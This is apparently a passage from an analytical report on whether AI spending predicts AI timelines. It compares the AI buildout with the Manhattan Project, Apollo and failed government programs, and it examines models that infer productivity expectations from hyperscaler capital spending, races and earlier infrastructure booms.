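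Electricity is a harder limit on a single site. Epoch AI calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City draws on average. Plants of over 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. Epoch AI still expected a government to be able to supply the power, by directing the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 to one place and using emergency powers to put its orders first. Aschenbrenner, who considered power the main constraint, calculated that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need more than a fifth of American electricity, about 1,200 new gas wells and $100 billion of generating plant. A 2026 check of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in development in the United States, including ten plants that Meta ordered for Hyperion. Such orders are a sign of money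 and intent, but how soon the power arrives depends on the wait for transformers and turbines.

A sudden surge of spending also raises prices, as happened with H100 rents in the winter of 2025–26. Epoch AI's budget of $244 billion a year was about as large as all the AI hardware spending it expected in the United States, but its calculation leaves out the effect of that much buying on chip prices. If chips cost 50% more, the training run would be a third smaller and come three to four months later. Some of the increase in AI's share of GDP therefore goes to chip makers and landlords as profit from scarcity and adds no compute. A government could avoid part of the price increase by requisitioning chips that companies already own, as Epoch AI's assumption of pooled resources implies.

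Compute is also an imperfect measure of what chips can do. In the year to late 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, nearly twice as fast as arithmetic capacity, because newer chips have better memory and connections. Forecasts in FLOP count only arithmetic, so they do not include this extra growth.

The hardest step to check is the one from benchmark scores to performance in a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its office to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. METR's doubling at Anthropic is also limited evidence about jobs, because it concerns tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder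 to measure. The time horizon has become hard to extend because someone has to find out how long a month-long task takes a person.

A forecaster therefore has to specify which task a date refers to. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats compute scaling as the key to AI progress, but it still predicts that the physical side of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital side by 2030. The same spending could produce AI that writes a laboratory's software years before it produces AI that shortens the laboratory's experiments.

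## Past programs and investors' bets as evidence on timing

People commonly argue from spending to AI timelines in two ways, neither of which involves estimating how much computing power the money buys. The argument by analogy is that the United States built the atomic bomb and landed on the Moon within years by spending heavily and fast, so AI companies will reach their goals on a similar schedule. The argument from investment is that companies know the technology better than outsiders do and would not put so much money into AI unless they expected it to transform the economy soon, so their spending is evidence that it will.

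### From peak spending to success

Both government programs reached their goals well after their spending peaked.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | December 1942 | May 1961 |
| Peak spending | August 1944 | Fiscal 1966 |
| Success | July 1945, first test | July 1969, first landing |
| Approval to success | 2 years 7 months | 8 years 2 months |
| Peak spending to success | 11 months | 3 to 4 years |

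Construction at the bomb project's sites peaked even earlier, in early 1944, about a year and a half before the test.

AI spending is still rising, and nobody can identify a peak until it has passed. If American AI investment peaked in 2028, the last year of Goldman Sachs' forecast, the two intervals from peak to success would end between mid-2029 and early 2032. Counting from approval is just as hard because nobody approved the AI buildout as a whole. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead gives mid-2025 on the bomb's schedule and early 2031 on Apollo's. The bomb's starting point is also debatable, since small-scale federal work on uranium began in 1939, and counting from then makes the project six years long.

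Funding can also peak without a program succeeding. Stine found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and federal energy research all rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Energy research funding peaked in fiscal 1980, but the United States continued to import oil.

The Manhattan Project's budget was a poor guide to when the bomb would be ready. According to the monthly records posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce, the project had spent its first estimate of $148 million by early September 1943, 22 months before the test, and it eventually spent $2.2 billion. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and the project passed that sum in January 1944. By the end of June 1945, about two weeks before the test, it had spent roughly $1.7 billion. Someone measuring progress by the share of the original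 budget spent would have expected a bomb in 1943.

Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the decade for Apollo, and NASA then asked Congress for the money it thought it needed to meet that deadline. Because the budget was based on the schedule, Apollo is weak evidence that a program with a similar budget would take a similar time. AI companies instead base their budgets on expected sales, what rivals are doing and how many chips they can get.

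### Programs that missed their goals

People cite the bomb and the Moon landing because they succeeded. Governments have also announced large technical goals and missed them.

| Program | Money | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, US, 1980–86 | $88 billion allotted, under $20 billion of it available at once | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | Closed with a few plants built or under way |
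| Strategic Defense Initiative, US, 1983–93 | Over $30 billion | Make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" | Never deployed |
| Fifth Generation computers, Japan, 1982–92 | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | Lead the world with computers built for reasoning | Missed many of its goals |
| War on Cancer, US, from 1971 | Roughly $100 billion by 2009 | Defeat cancer | Many cancers treatable, still a major killer |

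The Synthetic Fuels Corporation backed plants meant to turn coal and shale into gas and liquid fuel. Its $88 billion was about 3% of GDP in 1980, as large a share as Apollo took over its whole life. Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels* explains that the production target was unrealistic because it required ten plants within seven years, each of which would have produced 50,000 barrels a day, cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and used untested technology.

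At the start of 1983 only two major plants were under construction, according to Resources for the Future's *Synfuels* (1983). Their planned output was 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the target, and both had received government help before the corporation existed. The Congressional Research Service (1983) judged that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. Oil prices had already begun to fall, and companies withdrew from their projects. The government never spent most of the $88 billion, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a country spends at Apollo's scale. It is more useful as a warning that announced budgets may go unspent, since such budgets make up most of the AI buildout's projected $10.3 trillion.

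The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, is a fairer test because the government did spend the money. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, put the cost at over $30 billion through fiscal 1993. That is more than $60 billion in 2025 dollars, about twice the cost of the bomb project. In 1991 Frank Conahan, a senior GAO official, told Congress that the program had shown "persistent optimism" in planning and starting projects. In May 1993, ten years after Reagan's announcement, the Secretary of Defense declared the end of the "Star Wars era". Defenders of the program, including the National Institute for Public Policy in *From the Archive* (2023), credit it with technology that led to today's missile defenses. Even if they are right, those defenses came later than planned and are much smaller than the shield Reagan proposed.

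Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest of the four to AI in subject. Its engineers tried to build computers that used many processors at once to draw conclusions by logical inference. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counted around 100 young engineers. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, they built five models of a parallel inference machine, one of them with 512 processors. In June 1992 The New York Times reported, in a story that San José State University reproduces, that the project had failed to produce technology Japan's computer industry wanted. The project cost about $1 billion in 2025 dollars, a thirtieth of what the atomic bomb cost, so someone who believes that scale is what matters can fairly discount it.

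The War on Cancer never had a defined endpoint, so its success is hard to judge. The $100 billion in the table covers only spending by the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder. Wellerstein thinks the program's reputation for failure may be unjustified, given how many cancers doctors can now treat and how much researchers learned.

The missile shield is enough to refute the general claim that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project produces the intended result within a few years. But the six programs weren't a random sample, so two successes and four disappointments don't imply that AI has a one-in-three chance of success.

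### Threat, goal and customer

Stine proposed comparing programs by their funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal, and who would use the technology. The Manhattan Project and Apollo looked alike on these criteria, while energy research looked very different. The table applies the last three criteria to the other programs and to AI. Some of the entries are matters of judgment.

| Program | Perceived threat | Clear goal | Government as customer | Goal met |
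|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A German bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Soviet lead in space | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal energy research | Costly, insecure oil | No | No | No |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Costly, insecure oil | Yes | No | No |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Soviet missiles | Partly | Yes | No |
| Fifth Generation | Foreign computer makers | Partly | No | No |
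| War on Cancer | Disease | No | Mostly no | Partly |
| AI buildout | Rival companies, China | No | Mostly no | – |

The missile shield did well on these tests and still failed, so the tests leave something out, possibly whether engineers already knew the technology could work. The US government scaled up the bomb project only after British physicists had produced encouraging calculations. Apollo mostly combined and accelerated existing technologies, according to Florida State University's summary of research by the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley. The missile shield depended on weapons that nobody had shown could stop a large attack.

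AI falls between these cases. For more than a decade, developers have seen larger training runs produce better models, so they are not betting on an untried principle. But nobody has shown that the same method leads to a system that can do all human work.

#### No agreed finish line

A Moon landing is easy to recognize, but forecasts of when AI will succeed depend heavily on what counts as success. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), a working paper by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, cites two such forecasts. In March 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus put artificial general intelligence at about 2028, down from about 2060 four years earlier. An older survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 19-year gap partly reflects different respondents and survey dates, but "every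 task" is also a much harder standard.

Without a defined end goal, the analogy can't give a date even if it holds in every other respect. It could still give dates for narrower goals, such as completing a certain kind of software task without help, but AI may reach these long before spending peaks, in which case the intervals from the atomic bomb and Apollo programs wouldn't apply.

The lack of a government customer has both drawbacks and advantages for AI investment. The Army wanted the bomb at almost any price, while AI companies have to sell what they make, and private buyers gave up on synthetic fuels when oil got cheaper. But a synthetic fuel plant earned nothing until it was finished, whereas AI developers sell each model while they work on the next. Those sales can sustain funding without an agreed goal, while energy research never had lasting funding without one.

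#### Wellerstein's objection

In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein objected to calls for a "new Manhattan Project" for everything from solar power to nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union fell. He argued that people use it to mean a big government investment and forget that secrecy shaped the whole project. Officials kept Congress out, which hid a fivefold overrun on Vannevar Bush's $400 million estimate, and they barely discussed the shift from building a bomb out of fear of Germany to using it on Japan.

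Little of this applies directly to AI. AI companies publish their capital spending every quarter, and shareholders can object to it. Like the past programs, though, they keep much of their research secret, and their spending plans have grown quickly. A change of purpose is harder to identify in AI because the companies never agreed on one purpose.

Wellerstein's remaining point, that the bomb was mainly an industrial project, matters more for timing. AI is similar in that most of its spending also goes to facilities and equipment. But physicists could estimate how much bomb material a weapon needed, so they could use the factories' output to predict roughly when one would be ready. Nobody has a comparable figure for the computing power that general intelligence needs, although Cotra and others have tried to estimate one.

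The managers of the Manhattan Project paid for two kinds of bomb material because they didn't know which would work. Funding rival AI labs looks like a similar hedge, but the labs mostly train similar models on similar chips, so a flaw in their shared method would probably slow all of them.

Apollo is a precedent for reaching a technical goal on time, but a poor one for rapid economic transformation. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify American industries and counties that specialized in space-related work before NASA's money arrived. This let them separate the effect of the contracts from growth that would have happened anyway. Companies with NASA contracts often expanded their workforce and capital by 35% to 50%, but neighboring regions and other local industries gained little. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about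 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending.

### Investment as revealed expectation

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want or expect from what they do with their money. For AI investment to be evidence on timing, its size has to reflect what managers expect, and the managers have to be right.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, worked out the first step in their June 2026 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They assume a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity. If AI computing becomes twice as productive, the companies that provide it want twice as many data centers. The Wachters work backward from the data centers to infer the gain in productivity.

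The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion on capital expenditure in 2022, before the boom. The Wachters take this as the cost of replacing worn-out capital that loses a quarter of its value each year, which implies a stock of $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. Spending from 2024 through 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including estimates for 2026 and 2027. The gain in productivity, m, is then

m = (I ÷ K + 1 − d) ÷ (1 + 3d)

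where I is the four years' investment, K the original stock and d the depreciation rate. The result is 2.7. At that value the companies want about $1,670 billion of capital. They spend $1,200 billion in the first year to replace old equipment and reach the new level, and then about $420 billion in each of the next three years to stay there. Real companies expand more gradually, but the total is what counts in this calculation.

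The estimate isn't very sensitive to the assumed life of the equipment. A five-year life gives 2.5, and a three-year life gives 3.0. The estimate for 2027, which makes up 44% of the total, matters more. No company had issued formal guidance for that year when the Wachters wrote. Using only 2024 to 2026 gives 2.0.

The 2.7-fold gain applies only to the AI sector, which the Wachters put at about 3% of the economy before the boom. By their calculation, it adds about 5% to GDP by 2030 and raises AI's share of output to 8%. That is far more than the 0.7% productivity gain over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, but far less than a transformation of the economy. Companies could therefore rationally spend what they plan to through 2027 without expecting transformative AI.

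### Where the dates come from

The paper's larger numbers come from further jumps in productivity, each as big as the first. The Wachters assume a 50% chance of such a jump in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

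These probabilities are the Wachters' assumptions and don't come from the investment data. They chose 50% because it expresses the greatest uncertainty, and they chose the years because industry forecasts cover them. The paper's 75% chance of transformative AI by 2030 follows from these assumptions.

One timing estimate in the paper comes from investors' expectations. S&P 500 shares paid dividends of only about 1.06% of their price in May 2026. Investors who accept such low dividends must expect them to grow quickly, and the Wachters put that growth at about 7% a year after inflation. If jumps in AI productivity produce all of that growth, the chance of a jump must be about 4% a year after 2030. At that rate, there is a 44% chance of no jump in the first twenty years.

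This is far from a forecast of imminent transformation, and the 4% is uncertain. The calculation assumes that investors demand a 5% premium for holding shares rather than safe bonds. With a 3% premium, it gives a little under 3% a year. American companies also return much of their cash by buying back shares, which lowers the dividend yield for reasons unrelated to AI.

There is a more basic difficulty. What an investor will pay for an uncertain future payoff depends on three unknowns at once:

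value today = p × V ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here p is the probability of the payoff, V its size, t the years until it arrives and r the yearly return the investor requires. The Wachters use 15% for r. At that rate, a payoff twice as large justifies the same spending if it arrives five years later or is half as likely. We therefore can't tell from spending alone whether a company expects a modest success soon or sees a small chance of an enormous success in the 2030s.

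Executives' public forecasts are much bolder than their spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" around 2028. The Wachters treat it as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, for a total of about $52 trillion. That would take about three further jumps in productivity, one more than their singularity scenario allows. If executives believe such forecasts, the model implies they should be spending more. Shortages of chips and power may be holding them back, or they may be less certain than they sound.

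### Races and overbuilding

The Wachters say their method identifies what managers believe, and that a bubble or a race could make those beliefs wrong or the spending excessive. In a race, a company invests partly to take customers from rivals, so total spending can rise even if nobody expects more from the technology.

A textbook contest shows how. Suppose n companies compete for a single prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If each company chooses its spending to maximize its own expected profit, the total comes to

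total spending = V × (n − 1) ÷ n

Two companies competing for a $1 trillion prize spend $500 billion in total, while five spend $800 billion in total. Adding three rivals raises total spending by 60%, even though the prize is the same.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) built a much fuller model of this kind for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in *The AI investment race*. In it, companies compete for a few dominant positions, borrow to commit money early, and hold stakes in one another. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, he estimated that the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to lower prices.

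Combining his estimates with the Wachters' formula gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect, because the two models define the sector differently. If only two-thirds of the spending reflects expected productivity, the 2.7-fold gain falls to 1.9 and the addition to GDP to about 3%. If only one-third does, the gain falls to 1.2 and the addition to GDP to about 0.6%. Rivalry could thus account for most of the optimism about productivity that the spending seems to show.

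The Wachters reply by assuming that each company acts as if it alone will survive, then calculating its expected gain from its own spending. Even then, the gains range from twofold at Amazon to sixfold at Oracle. But a company that expects to take over its rivals' customers would also want much more capital, even if the technology hadn't improved. The gap between Oracle and Amazon supports this explanation, because they buy similar chips and a technological gain three times as large at Oracle is hard to believe. Oracle started from a small base and is trying to catch up.

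Other researchers find too little investment. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that a marginal improvement in AI capability is worth 17% more to society than to the company that makes it. This result holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the reaction that drives a race, but it still matters for inferring beliefs from spending. A company's spending understates the technology's value when users gain more than they pay for, and overstates it when the company gains at its rivals' expense. Nobody has yet measured both effects in one model.

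*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing toward general AI that might prove catastrophic. In the model, when the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. More resources per company always bring the expected arrival closer. The model therefore supports the view that the AI boom brings general AI sooner, but it doesn't predict when, and it gives no reason to read the spending as confidence in a good result.

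#### Railroads and telecoms

Investors in earlier booms were often right about the technology but wrong about when it would pay off. The BIS *Annual Economic Report 2026* compares AI with the booms in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and dotcoms in the 1990s. In each case a breakthrough attracted more capital than it could repay, and investment then fell sharply enough to cause a recession.

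The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. By the fall of 1872, Ahamed reports, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, and had raised $14 million by the beginning of 1873. He made up part of the shortfall with his depositors' money, and his bank failed that September. Within two years a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Yet the railroads went on to drive economic growth for half a century. Cooke was right that the country would use the railroad, but he was too early, since the Northern Pacific did not complete its line until 1883, ten years after his bank failed.

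The telecom boom ended similarly. Several new telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and WorldCom's failure in 2002 was the largest American bankruptcy at the time. Much of the fiber they and their competitors laid is still in use. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar describes a general pattern across railroads, electricity and telecoms in which investors lost money but the infrastructure remained for others to use.

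He doubts that AI will follow it, because chips don't last nearly as long as track or fiber. Their short life also changes what we can infer about timing from an investment. Someone who laid track in 1872 could be ten years early and still leave a useful railroad to whoever bought it out of bankruptcy, but a company that buys servers in 2026 needs most of the revenue by about 2031.

Investors also disagree about the odds of transformative AI. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues observed that share prices had run far ahead of debt market pricing. Part of this gap arises because shareholders collect the gains from a huge success, while lenders get only their interest. A small chance of transformative AI can therefore raise share prices substantially while hardly affecting bond prices.

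Companies have made only short commitments. Meta can leave the Hyperion campus at the end of each four-year lease from 2033 on, and Anthropic can still cancel some of its computing agreements. Buying servers does show that companies expect customers to pay for computing over the next five years or so, but AI systems no more capable than today's could meet that expectation if enough people used them.
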